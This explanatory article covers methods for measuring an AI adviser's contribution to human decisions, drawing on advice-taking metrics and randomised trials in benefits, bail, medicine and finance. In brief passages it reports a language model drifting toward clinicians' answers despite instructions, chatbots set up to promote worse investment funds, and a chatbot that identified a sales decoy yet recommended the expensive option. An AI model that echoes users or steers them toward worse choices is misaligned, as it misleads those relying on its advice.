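# Can the degree of an AI's contribution to a joint human-machine decision be measured?

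## What is being asked when someone asks how much an AI contributed to a decision?

A joint decision is one that a person makes after receiving relevant output from an AI system. The output may be a recommendation, a score, a summary of a file or a draft of the decision, and the person remains free to follow, alter or ignore it. Researchers in statistics, psychology, computer science and law have developed several ways to quantify the AI's contribution. The result matters to a claimant who wants to appeal, the employer who pays for the system and the person who signed the decision, and some laws now impose duties that depend on it. The methods often give different results for the same facts, in large part because the question of how much the AI contributed combines several questions.

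Suppose a benefits officer must decide an unemployment claim. She has read the file and leans toward approval. She then describes the claim to an advisory language model, meaning a conversational AI that a person consults before deciding but that does not carry out the decision. Its answer recommends refusal because the claimant appears to have left the job voluntarily. The officer goes back to the file, finds the resignation letter and refuses the claim. How much did the AI contribute to the refusal?

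Nevada has come close to this arrangement. *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, in The Nevada Independent, reports that the state's employment department has been introducing a Google tool for appeals over unemployment benefits. The tool reviews the evidence from a hearing, checks the relevant state law and drafts a ruling, which a human referee must sign. Officials expect the tool to take five minutes per ruling and the referee another 10 to 30 minutes to review it. Without AI, the process takes between 10 minutes and several hours. The department's director calls the AI a tool whose work humans will always review, while state senator Skip Daly fears that staff will "get comfortable with it". They disagree about how much the AI will contribute, but neither puts a number on it. The contract with Google requires state workers to find nine in ten rulings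 correct, but this measures accuracy rather than the AI's contribution. The tool could meet that target whether referees ruled exactly as they had before or signed every ruling it produced.

### Four questions in one word

People who ask how much an AI contributed may want to know whether it changed the choice. In the officer's case it seems to have done so, since she leaned toward approval and ended with refusal. Whether it made the choice better is a separate question, as a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, illustrates. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) randomised whether a judge in bail hearings saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring formula (not a language model) that uses an arrested person's age and criminal history. The judge could either demand cash bail or release the person on a signature. Seeing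 the recommendation changed some decisions, making the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often. But the trial detected no change in the share of people the judge misclassified, for instance by demanding bail from someone who would have turned up to court anyway.

Suppose the refusal was wrong, and the claimant fell behind on her rent because of it. She may ask how much of the blame belongs to the officer and how much to the AI, or to the company behind it. Knowing that the AI's advice changed the decision is not enough to calculate those shares. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (2026) addresses the same problem in medicine, using a patient who smoked, had contact with asbestos and fell ill. Nobody can observe which mechanism produced the disease, so the method starts from a rule, for example that a sole active cause bears 100%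 of the responsibility and two active causes bear 50% each. It then averages the shares over the possible mechanisms, giving more weight to those that are more probable given that the patient is ill. Data can improve the weights, but the even split is a choice, and data from more patients could not refute someone who preferred 70 and 30.

People may also want to know who supplied the goals and the reasons, because an AI can supply these without changing the choice. Suppose the officer had meant to refuse the claim all along because of a missing form, and the model's answer drew her attention to the resignation. The claim fails either way, but the reason in the letter now comes from the model, and the appeal will depend on that reason. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) describes one student who types every word of an essay whose central thesis came from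 a language model, and another who dictates every goal and constraint but has the model write the text. A teacher cannot tell which is which from the essays alone. When Kim and colleagues traced who had introduced what in 638 real conversations, they found that the models accounted for 11–26% of the shaping of goals, and for a larger share of the detailed requirements than of the overall direction.

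Where a reason came from is still different from who stands behind it. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) compares a peer reviewer who has an AI polish the wording of a review with one who submits a model's objections and could not defend them. In Ye's view, reviewers may adopt a model's criticism if they have assessed it independently and can argue for it. By that standard, the officer who went back and found the resignation letter made the reason her own, while a colleague who copied the same sentence into the refusal without opening the file did not.

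Evaluations tend to conflate these questions. In 2024 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, piloted a tool that uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews for the officials who decide the cases. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), officials with the summaries got through transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, and a check on a sample of decisions found similar quality in both groups. None of the officials whom the evaluators interviewed felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. The tool may still have changed decisions as well as saving time. Overall quality could be similar even if many decisions changed, as long as the good and bad changes balanced out, and an official would find it hard to notice that a summary had influenced them by leaving out a fact.

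Alsherif and Deen (2026) make a version of this objection in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing by a digital rights campaigner and a university co-author. They argue that the tool generates text that an official reads before deciding, so a human signature at the end does not remove the tool's effect. The pilot also made the tool look somewhat better than it was, because specialists had checked every summary beforehand and withdrawn the 9% that contained errors or gaps.

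### Many decisions or one

An AI's average contribution is its effect across many decisions, while its single-decision contribution is its part in one of them. Lawyers have long dealt with this distinction. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) introduces it through a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The plaintiffs had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had caused diabetes in particular women. The court thought the general claim worth considering only for the 80 mg dose, and it held that neither of the two women whose cases served as tests had shown that Lipitor caused her diabetes.

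The specific claim can remain uncertain even when the events are known. With a forecast, the event has not happened yet, and one can wait and see. In a question of attribution, as Dawid and Musio point out, we already know that the woman took the drug and developed diabetes, but not whether the drug caused the diabetes. Similarly, the benefits officer's chat log contains the advice and her file contains the refusal, but more records of either would not reveal whether she would have refused without the advice.

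The Dane County trial covered nearly 1,900 hearings, enough to estimate how much the formula's recommendation influenced the judge's decisions on average. Nobody could use that estimate to identify any one person who was required to post bail because of the formula. A defence lawyer would need to identify such a person, but a county deciding whether to keep the formula would not.

### Causing an outcome and deserving blame for it

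Proving that an AI helped cause an outcome would not settle who deserves blame. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define causal responsibility as the actual contribution of human involvement to a system's outcomes, and distinguish it from role duties, moral responsibility and legal liability. An AI's causal responsibility can be understood in the same way, as its causal contribution to what happened. Douer and Meyer also warn that putting a human into the loop does not guarantee that person a meaningful role, especially when all the information comes from automation that the person cannot independently evaluate. This warning is relevant to the Nevada referee.

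Causal responsibility and blame can differ greatly. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern imagine a firing squad of ten marksmen. One rifle holds live bullets and the other nine hold blanks, and none of the marksmen knows which rifle is live. They fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10, because Chockler and Halpern define blame as the responsibility an agent should expect to bear, given what the agent knew before acting. This definition is narrower than moral blame because it leaves out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, but it fits the officer's situation fairly well. If she follows a wrong recommendation, she may bear full causal responsibility for the wrong refusal, while her blame depends on what she knew, or ought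 to have known, about how often the model errs.

A large contribution is therefore not in itself a fault. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, criticise methods that infer blame from the size of a contribution, because these assign most of the blame to whichever party did most of the work. They propose judging each party against what it should have known. Ordinary intuition may not separate contribution from blame so carefully. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI gave instructions and a human carried them out. Participants judged the human to be both more causal and more blameworthy. If people react to advice in a similar way, they will judge the officer who signs to be more causal and more blameworthy than the AI, whatever the chat log contains.

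### What a measure has to fix

A number for an AI's contribution means little until someone specifies four things. The first is the quantity being measured, which could be a count of changed choices, a gain in accuracy, a share of blame or a tally of who introduced which reason. The second is the baseline, or what the AI is compared with. The third is the unit, which could be anything from one claim to an agency's whole caseload. The fourth is the evidence, which could be a randomised trial, a note of what the officer thought before seeing the advice, a chat log or an interview. A conversational adviser complicates all four because its output depends partly on what the person typed.

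The baseline is the easiest of these to leave unstated. An officer who lost access to the language model would probably use a search engine or ask a colleague, and so would still get part of what the AI seemed to contribute. Using the obvious baseline, no help at all, would therefore probably overstate the AI's contribution.

A different baseline can even reverse the conclusion about whether working with AI helps. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium effect by the usual conventions. For 171 of the results, the experimenters had also tested the AI by itself, so the pair could be compared with whichever of the two did better alone. In that comparison, the pair did worse by 0.35 standard deviations. Results varied greatly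 between experiments, and those that tested the AI alone may be atypical, so neither figure can be applied directly to a particular benefits office. An agency should compare officers with and without the tool to decide whether to provide it, and compare officers using the tool with the AI alone to find out whether the officers still add anything.

### One hundred claims

Measures are easier to compare when they start from the same facts. The facts that follow are an invention for that purpose.

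Suppose an officer decides 100 claims with advice from a language model. For each claim, the officer records a first judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, then reads the recommendation and makes the final decision. The AI recommends approving 50 claims and refusing 50. The officer's first judgement agrees with the AI on 80 claims, 40 of each kind, and the officer keeps to all of these. On the other 20, 10 of each kind, the officer switches to the AI's recommendation in 12 (six of each kind) and keeps the first judgement in eight. A later review, with complete records, establishes the right answer to every claim.

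| | Claims | AI recommended approval / refusal | First judgement right | AI right | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer and AI agreed from the start | 80 | 40 / 40 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Officer switched | 12 | 6 / 6 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Officer held | 8 | 4 / 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| All claims | 100 | 50 / 50 | 75 | 85 | 87 |

Each claim can only be approved or refused, so exactly one of the two is right whenever the officer and the AI differ. All 12 switches replaced a wrong judgement with a right one. In the eight cases where the officer resisted switching, the officer was right in five and wrong in three. Both were wrong in 10 of the 80 claims on which they agreed from the start, and there was no disagreement to prompt a second look.

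The final decision matches the AI's recommendation in 92 of the 100 claims. This agreement rate is the easiest figure to collect, because it requires only the recommendations and the decisions. But the officer had reached 80 of those 92 decisions before the recommendation appeared, so an agency that reported 92% as the AI's contribution would be counting decisions the officer had already made. In practice, people's decisions often match recommendations they have not seen. In the Dane County trial, the judge made the choice that the formula favoured in about 70% of the hearings in which the judge never saw the recommendation.

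The example also treats the first judgement as what the officer would have decided alone, an assumption that needs its own test. An officer who knows that advice is coming may read the file more quickly than she would without it, and one who has written down a view may defend it more stubbornly afterwards. In the first case, some of the 12 switches would be corrections she would have made herself with more time on the file.

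## How far do people move toward an AI's advice?

Psychologists use the officer's sequence of first judgement, advice and final decision to study how people take advice from one another. They call it a judge-advisor system, where the judge is the person who has to decide. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* credits Sniezek and Buckley with introducing it, and researchers who study AI have adopted it. In a typical recent experiment, described in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation and predicted again.

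This design yields several measures. One is the agreement rate, which is 92% for the officer. Another is the switch fraction, the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer after initially disagreeing with it, out of all cases of initial disagreement. The officer disagreed at first on 20 claims and switched on 12, so her switch fraction is 60%.

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

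weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the officer estimates that a claimant received $100 too much, the AI estimates $200, and she settles on $150. She has moved $50 of the $100 between her estimate and the AI's, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it. If she had reacted against the advice and gone down to $50, the weight would be −0.5. But *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026), a review of such measures, defines the weight with absolute distances, which would turn the −0.5 into 0.5 and count a move away from the advice as a move toward it.

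People usually move less than halfway toward the advice they receive. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested poor quality, 37% when it gave no hint of quality, and 48% when it suggested good quality. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists several possible explanations, including that people anchor on their own first estimate and that they know the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind the adviser's.

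People in such experiments can give a chatbot's advice more weight than another person's. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, asked students to estimate how much of a partly machine-generated news article a human had written. The students then saw an estimate from either ChatGPT or a fellow student, and they gave more weight to ChatGPT's. Their accuracy improved mainly when they relied on good advice.

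The size of the weight also depends on how researchers calculate it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment with 69 participants. When estimated with a statistical model fitted to all the relevant rounds together, the weight on a personal AI's advice was 0.55, the same as for a human expert. The standard ratio, calculated round by round after some exclusions, was 0.41 for the AI and 0.44 for the expert. Both methods found that participants gave the two advisers about equal weight.

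### Good switches and bad ones

None of these figures shows whether the person was wise to move. Measures of appropriate reliance address this by also taking the right answer into account. One common pair, which Campagner and colleagues credit to Schemmer and co-workers, covers cases where either the person's first judgement or the advice was right, but not both. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched when the advice was right and their first judgement was wrong. Relative self-reliance is how often they held when their first judgement was right and the advice was wrong. The AI was right in 15 of the officer's 20 disagreements with it, and she switched in 12 of those, so her relative AI reliance is 80%. She was right in the other five and held in all of them, so her relative self-reliance is 100%.

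A colleague with the same claims, first judgements and recommendations could also switch 12 times, abandoning all five of her right judgements and only seven of her wrong ones. Her agreement rate would still be 92% and her switch fraction 60%. But her relative AI reliance would fall to 47% and her relative self-reliance to zero, and she would decide 77 claims correctly instead of 87. An agency that collected only agreement and switches could not tell the two officers apart.

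### High agreement, little influence

Campagner and colleagues applied a set of these measures to four medical studies. They report 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the four samples they describe add up to 314 people. In every study the clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. The X-ray study used a real model, while the other three used a simulated AI with a fixed accuracy.

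An influence index is meant to separate the AI's influence from agreement that was already there. It is the agreement between the clinician and the AI after the advice minus their agreement before it, with both corrected for the agreement that chance alone would produce.

The officer and the AI each approve half of the 100 claims, so they would agree on about 50 by chance. Her first judgements matched the AI's on 80 claims, which is 30 more than chance out of a possible 50, or 0.60. Her final decisions matched on 92, which is 42 more than chance, or 0.84. Her influence index is the difference between the two scores, 0.24, while her final agreement rate is 92%.

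The four studies show a similar gap:

| Study | Clinicians | Accuracy of the AI | Final agreement with the AI | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 80% | 81% | 0.13 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 70% | 79% | 0.18 |
| X-rays of the spine | 7 | 78% | 72% | 0.27 |
| MRI scans of the knee | 12 | 80% | 71% | 0.00 |

Much of the agreement could arise without the AI influencing anyone. In the MRI study, the radiologists and the simulated AI agreed 71% of the time. The radiologists were right 79% of the time before they saw any advice, and the AI was right 80% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on about 63% of yes-or-no questions and both wrong on about 4%, so they would agree on about 67% even if no radiologist ever looked at the AI's answer.

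The individual indices are less reliable than the general pattern. The highest, 0.27, comes from only seven orthopaedists, who each read 12 X-rays. The index of zero for MRI seems inconsistent with Campagner and colleagues' breakdown of the same study, in which every subgroup of radiologists scores between 0.03 and 0.18. A high index also doesn't mean that the AI helped. The index was 0.46 among orthopaedists with low confidence, yet they changed their minds for the worse slightly more often than for the better.

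Results from different studies are also comparable only if they use the same denominator. Campagner and colleagues treat their "deference strength" as another name for the switch fraction, but they divide switches by all recommendations instead of by initial disagreements. The officer would score 12% on their measure and 60% on the usual one.

### When the person and the AI already agree

If the officer's first estimate is $100 and the AI also says $100, the weight of advice cannot be calculated, because its formula divides by the gap between them. Small gaps can also produce misleading weights. With a first estimate of $100, advice of $102 and a final figure of $110, the weight is 5, which is a poor measure of how much the AI mattered. Researchers deal with this by excluding small gaps or capping the weight. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* leaves out rounds in which the gap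 was under five units and forces the remaining weights to lie between 0 and 1. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, cap the weight at 5 in either direction, allowing values above 1 because a person may end up more confident than the adviser.

Trimming fixes the arithmetic, but it can't show how the AI affected people when it confirmed what they already thought, as it did in 80 of the officer's 100 claims. Suppose she was 60% sure of a refusal, saw that the AI agreed, became 95% sure and closed the file. Her decision didn't change, so neither the switch fraction nor the influence index measures any effect. But the AI's agreement may have kept her from checking the file again, which could have mattered in the 10 claims that both got wrong.

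Asking people how confident they are before and after the advice captures some of this. Campagner and colleagues include confidence in their measure of appropriate reliance. If the person and the AI were both right from the start and the person stayed right, the case counts as appropriate only if the person became more confident. If both were wrong and the person stayed wrong, it counts only if the person became less confident. This makes the score depend heavily on the confidence ratings. The officer made 17 good choices where she and the AI disagreed, but her score could be anything from 17% to 97%, depending on how her confidence changed in the other 80 claims. And a clinician who starts at the top of the confidence scale cannot become more confident, so a correct diagnosis that the AI confirms does not count as appropriate reliance.

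Another approach is to record each judgement as a degree of confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues asked people yes-or-no questions, such as whether a comment was sarcastic, and had them answer on a slider that ran from "definitely" one answer to "definitely" the other. This let them calculate a weight of advice for a choice between two options. People seemed to decide first whether to use the advice and then how far to move. Labelling the same advice as coming from an AI or from humans changed how often participants used it, but made little difference to how far they moved when they did.

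An average weight of 0.4 could mean that everyone moved 40% of the way toward the advice, or that four people in ten adopted it outright and the other six ignored it. Fu and Hanaki analysed use and full adoption separately, and found that a wider gap between a student's estimate and the advice made the student more likely to use the advice but less likely to adopt it fully.

### What asking for a first judgement does

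All the measures except the agreement rate need a first judgement, and asking for one may change the decision that follows. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image, while the other eight had to enter a provisional diagnosis before the output appeared.

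When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had first recorded their own diagnoses. The difference came mostly from findings that did not threaten the animal's health. After seeing the AI's results, the radiologists who had diagnosed first revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses. Those 70 were about 5% of the diagnoses on which they had disagreed with the AI. The estimates are rough because the groups had only eight and eleven radiologists, but they suggest that a switch fraction from a two-step experiment can understate the AI's influence when people see its recommendation as soon as they open a file.

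Committing to a view before seeing the AI's advice may also make people think harder. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians reasoned aloud while making diagnoses. They did best when the AI's advice arrived after an initial diagnosis, less well when it came with the clinical information, and worst without any AI. Those who had diagnosed first worked through the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling right advice from wrong. This is a good reason to ask for first judgements in practice, but it makes the AI's contribution harder to measure, because some of the improvement comes from the request and not from the AI.

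The order did not have the same effect in a trial with a language model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 clinicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. Clinicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 85% overall, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group that saw the model's analysis first did about nine points better on the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient. Asking for a first judgement may therefore not always improve the final one.

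In the same trial, clinicians who went first pasted their answers into the chat, and the model's advice then drifted toward those answers, even though its instructions were to disregard them. Simpler forms of advice do not have this problem. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, and 3% of the time when the model had.

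The weight of advice assumes that the advice doesn't depend on the person's first judgement. Suppose the model's answer would be $200 on its own, but is $160 when the prompt includes the officer's first judgement of $100. If she settles on $150, her weight of advice is 0.83, but it would be 0.5 if measured against the model's independent answer of $200. She looks more reliant because the model's answer shifted toward hers. Keeping the first judgement out of the chat would help, but people often reveal what they think when they explain a problem to a chatbot.

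Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found a large difference between what ChatGPT chose when asked directly and what it advised in conversation. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity, some of them after a live chat with the model. When asked directly, it gave the charity the full £97 in 20 out of 20 attempts. In the conversations where it suggested a sum, the average was £36.70, almost the same as human advisers suggested. Participants rated the model's advice as far more convincing than a human's, but final donations did not differ detectably between those advised by the model and those advised by a human, which suggests that ratings of how convincing an adviser is are a poor substitute for measuring what people do.

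### Deferring and being convinced

Two officers can move the same distance toward the model's advice for different reasons. One might check the model's argument about the resignation and find it sound, while the other sees the word "refuse" and assumes that the model knows best. Both officers would have the same weight of advice and switch fraction, so neither measure shows whether an officer checked the argument.

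In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) studied how people respond to moral advice from a language model. The dilemmas were everyday ones, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the $200 already agreed or to a stranger online for $300. In the first study, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o but labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a doctorate. The advice shifted their answers toward the recommended option, and the label made no detectable difference.

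The second study tested whether an adviser's record matters. Its 490 participants answered a dilemma, asked a chatbot other questions, and then answered the dilemma again with the chatbot's advice. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to give useless advice on the other questions. For example, it advised one person with idle teammates to hold daily sessions of interpretive dance. Answers to the dilemma moved by an average of 18.5 points on a 100-point scale, and participants who had seen absurd advice moved about as far as those who had seen good advice. This suggests that people responded to the content of the advice rather than the adviser's record.

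The third study suggests that the reasons had not convinced them. Its chatbot gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Landes and colleagues found that good reasons persuaded people no more than a bare recommendation did, while absurd reasons may have put them off. They conclude that people defer to the model one answer at a time, as long as nothing in the answer looks plainly wrong.

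That is a plausible reading, though the evidence does not establish it. Everyone knows why it is good to keep a promise to an uncle, so a recommendation given without reasons may remind people of them, and a person who then changes their answer has not simply deferred. This is less likely with an unemployment claim, because an officer who has overlooked a resignation letter cannot infer it from general knowledge. To learn whether she deferred, an investigator would need to know what she did between reading the recommendation and signing the refusal, starting with whether she opened the file again.

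## How much do decisions change when the AI is taken away?

Counterfactual removal compares the decisions people make with an AI to the ones they would have made without it. An agency might let its officers consult a language model on half of its claims, chosen at random, and have them decide the other half alone. By comparing the two halves, the agency can learn how much the model changes decisions overall, even if it cannot tell why a particular officer followed the model. Officers don't have to write down a first judgement, so the comparison avoids the risk that asking for one alters the final decision.

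Each claim could be decided with the AI or without it, but the agency only ever sees one of those decisions. It can still estimate the AI's effect across groups of claims by choosing at random which claims get the AI. The two groups should then be similar in everything else, such as how strong the claims are and how tired the officers were, so the decisions made without the AI show roughly how the other group would have been decided without it.

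### Twelve changed decisions and the same refusal rate

Suppose the agency tries this on 10,000 claims, 5,000 with the AI and 5,000 without, and its officers all behave like the one in the running example. On her own, she would refuse 50 of every 100 claims. With the AI, she changes six of those refusals to approvals and six approvals to refusals, so she still refuses 50. The agency would count 2,500 refusals in each group and might conclude that the AI had no effect, although it changed 600 of the 5,000 decisions made with it.

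An agency that uses an AI to help decide claims can measure how many decisions the AI changes by having it produce a recommendation for every claim but showing the recommendations to only one of two groups of officers. Suppose each group decides 5,000 claims. If the officers who don't see the recommendations agree with them on 4,000 claims (80%), and the officers who see them agree on 4,600 (92%), the AI changed 600 decisions, or 12% of the second group's total.

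That last step works because nobody in the example moves away from the AI's recommendation, but real officers might sometimes react against it. When there are only two options, the rise in agreement equals the share of decisions that the AI moved toward its recommendation minus the share that it moved away. Agreement would also rise from 80% to 92% if, in every 100 claims, the AI changed the officers' minds on all 20 where they would have disagreed with it and led them to reject its recommendation on eight where they would have agreed. The AI would then have changed 28% of the decisions. So the two agreement rates show that the AI changed between 12% and 28% of decisions.

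### A bail formula in two states

The Dane County trial, reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), used this design with real bail hearings. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and court staff calculated the formula's scores for all of them, but the judge received the printout only if the case number was even. Of the 943 people whose scores the judge did not see, 705 were released on a signature bond, as were 705 of the 948 whose scores the judge did see. Imai and colleagues concluded that the formula had "little overall impact" on the judge's decisions.

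Ben-Michael and colleagues later sorted a slightly updated version of the data by the formula's recommendation. Where it recommended cash bail, the judge demanded bail in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 52% after seeing it. Where it recommended release on a signature, the judge demanded bail in 15% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 11% with it. The two changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall bail rate stayed between 25% and 26%, much like the officer's refusal rate. The judge's agreement with the formula rose by the 5.6 points mentioned earlier, though with 1,891 cases the true increase could plausibly be about 2 to 10 points.

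It is harder to tell whether the changes were improvements than in the running example, where a review establishes every right answer. If the judge demands bail from someone, nobody learns whether that person would have stayed out of trouble if released on a signature. Ben-Michael and colleagues again rely on the randomisation, which should make the share of people who would have stayed out of trouble about the same in both groups. The judge either correctly released these people or needlessly demanded bail from them, so if correct releases go up by one percentage point, needless bail must go down by one percentage point.

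In the counts from the first analysis, people who were released on a signature and committed no new crime during the follow-up made up 52.4% of cases without the score and 53.1% with it, which implies that needless bail fell by 0.7 percentage points. Releases followed by a new crime fell by 1.1 points. The judge's mistakes of both kinds therefore fell by less than two points in total, which is too little to distinguish from chance in a trial of this size.

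*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a newer trial of the same formula, covering 9,855 cases from four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. Agreement with the formula rose from 42% to 48%, about as much as in Dane County, but here the share of people released without cash bail also rose, from 18% to 24%. The judges were much harsher than the formula, which favoured release in about two-thirds of cases, so nearly all of the disagreements were in the same direction and few changes in the decisions cancelled out. Effects of this size fit the conclusion of *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of the research on such tools, that the tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

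Even a measure of how often people agree with an AI can miss its influence. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial with child-protection teams, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 for how likely a child was to end up in foster care. When the teams had the score, they investigated about as many families as when they didn't, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Yet children for whom the score was available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries.

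Notes from the teams' meetings suggest why. Teams with the score talked more about family structure and recent changes at home, information the score did not contain. They seem to have used the score to direct their attention and then investigated different families from the ones it ranked highest. An agency that only checked how often decisions matched the score would have concluded that the score had no effect.

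### Trials with language models

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a tool at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. The tool uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit and shows a red alert when it detects a serious problem. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic. For the other half, it ran in what Penda calls shadow mode, recording alerts without showing them.

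Once the tool was in full use, 20% of visits with it ended with a red alert unresolved, compared with 40% of visits in shadow mode. Outside physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report feeling better. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

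In the first weeks, however, the two groups left about the same share of alerts unresolved. The gap opened after Penda made the tool faster and began coaching clinicians and sending them their own figures. The 20-point gap is therefore the combined effect of the tool and a campaign to get clinicians to use it.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, found some of the largest effects of a chatbot on decisions. Each participant chose how much of 100 units to invest per round, then invested that amount in each of six rounds, for real money. They chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. Whatever the index did, the first fund was better for participants who invested up to 66 units per round, and the second was better for those who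 invested more. A chatbot built on GPT-5 mini then promoted one of the funds, picked at random regardless of which was better for that participant.

Without any advice, 64% of people chose the better fund. When the chatbot promoted the better fund, 87% chose it, a gain of 24 points. When it promoted the worse fund, 34% chose the better one, a loss of 29 points. Across both versions, about 61% of people with a chatbot chose the better fund, three points fewer than without one. A researcher who recorded only whether people had a chatbot, and not which fund it promoted, would have concluded that it had little effect.

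The comparison with no advice is a little weaker because Greubel and colleagues ran the groups one after another on different days, and the groups differed in some characteristics. Adjusting for these differences changed the estimates only slightly, to a gain of 22 points and a loss of 30.

Maier and colleagues asked participants to split a possible £97 prize with a malaria charity, and gave one group no advice. That group donated £30.40 on average, compared with £28.30 after a chat with another person and £25.80 after a chat with ChatGPT. These differences could all be due to chance, but with roughly 140 people per group, the trial was too small to rule out that ChatGPT reduced donations by as much as £10.

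People can also change their minds without changing the average. Maier and colleagues asked everyone with an adviser for a provisional donation figure before the chat, and two people cut theirs by £96 and £73 after talking to ChatGPT. The group without advice was not asked for a provisional figure, so the comparison between advice and no advice also includes any effect of stating a figure first.

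How people get access to an AI can matter as much as what it recommends. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, tested this in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States, divided into four groups. The first had no AI, the second could consult a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the third had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering. The fourth also had to send a message, but its chatbot was told to ask questions rather than give answers.

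The participants then faced decisions that people often get wrong. In one, they were taxi drivers who had taken the more reliable of two routes to the airport. Some learned that the passenger had caught the flight and others that the passenger had missed it. A missed flight is not a good reason to switch to the less reliable route, but without AI, it made people 32 points more likely to switch. The increase was 10 points among those who had to consult the chatbot and about 26 among those who could choose whether to consult it. The second figure is too close to 32 to show that the chatbot helped.

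In another scenario, the same chatbot seems to have made people easier to manipulate. A plainly inferior magazine subscription was added to a list of offers as a decoy, a sales trick meant to promote the expensive offer. The decoy reduced the share of people choosing the cheapest offer by 10 percentage points without AI and by 30 points among those who had to use the chatbot. The chatbot often identified the decoy correctly and then recommended the expensive offer anyway.

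Uneven dropout is a serious problem for all these estimates. Among people without AI, 94% finished the survey, compared with 70% of those who had to use the chatbot and 65% of those whose chatbot asked questions. The people who stayed may have been more patient or more interested in AI than those who left. BIT calculated that some of its results could shrink considerably or reverse under the worst assumptions about who dropped out.

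### Why the effects differ so much

An AI can change a choice between two options only if it recommends something the person would not have chosen anyway. The size of its effect therefore depends on how often that happens and on how often the person then gives way. The officer would disagree with the AI on 20% of claims and gives way on 60% of those, which produces the 12%. The same calculation is possible for the trials that recorded what the AI recommended, or would have recommended:

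| | Choice differs from the recommendation, without advice | Choice differs, with advice | Drop, in points | Drop as a share of the first column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer in the running example | 20% | 8% | 12 | 60% |
| Bail formula, Dane County | 30% | 24% | 6 | 19% |
| Bail formula, Utah | 58% | 52% | 6 | 10% |
| Chatbot promoting the better fund | 36% | 13% | 24 | 65% |
| Chatbot promoting the worse fund | 64% | 34% | 29 | 46% |

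The last column is like the switch fraction from the previous section, except that it compares groups instead of following one person and subtracts any moves away from the recommendation. The formula raised agreement by about six points in both states, but the last column is lower for Utah because judges there started with nearly twice as much disagreement.

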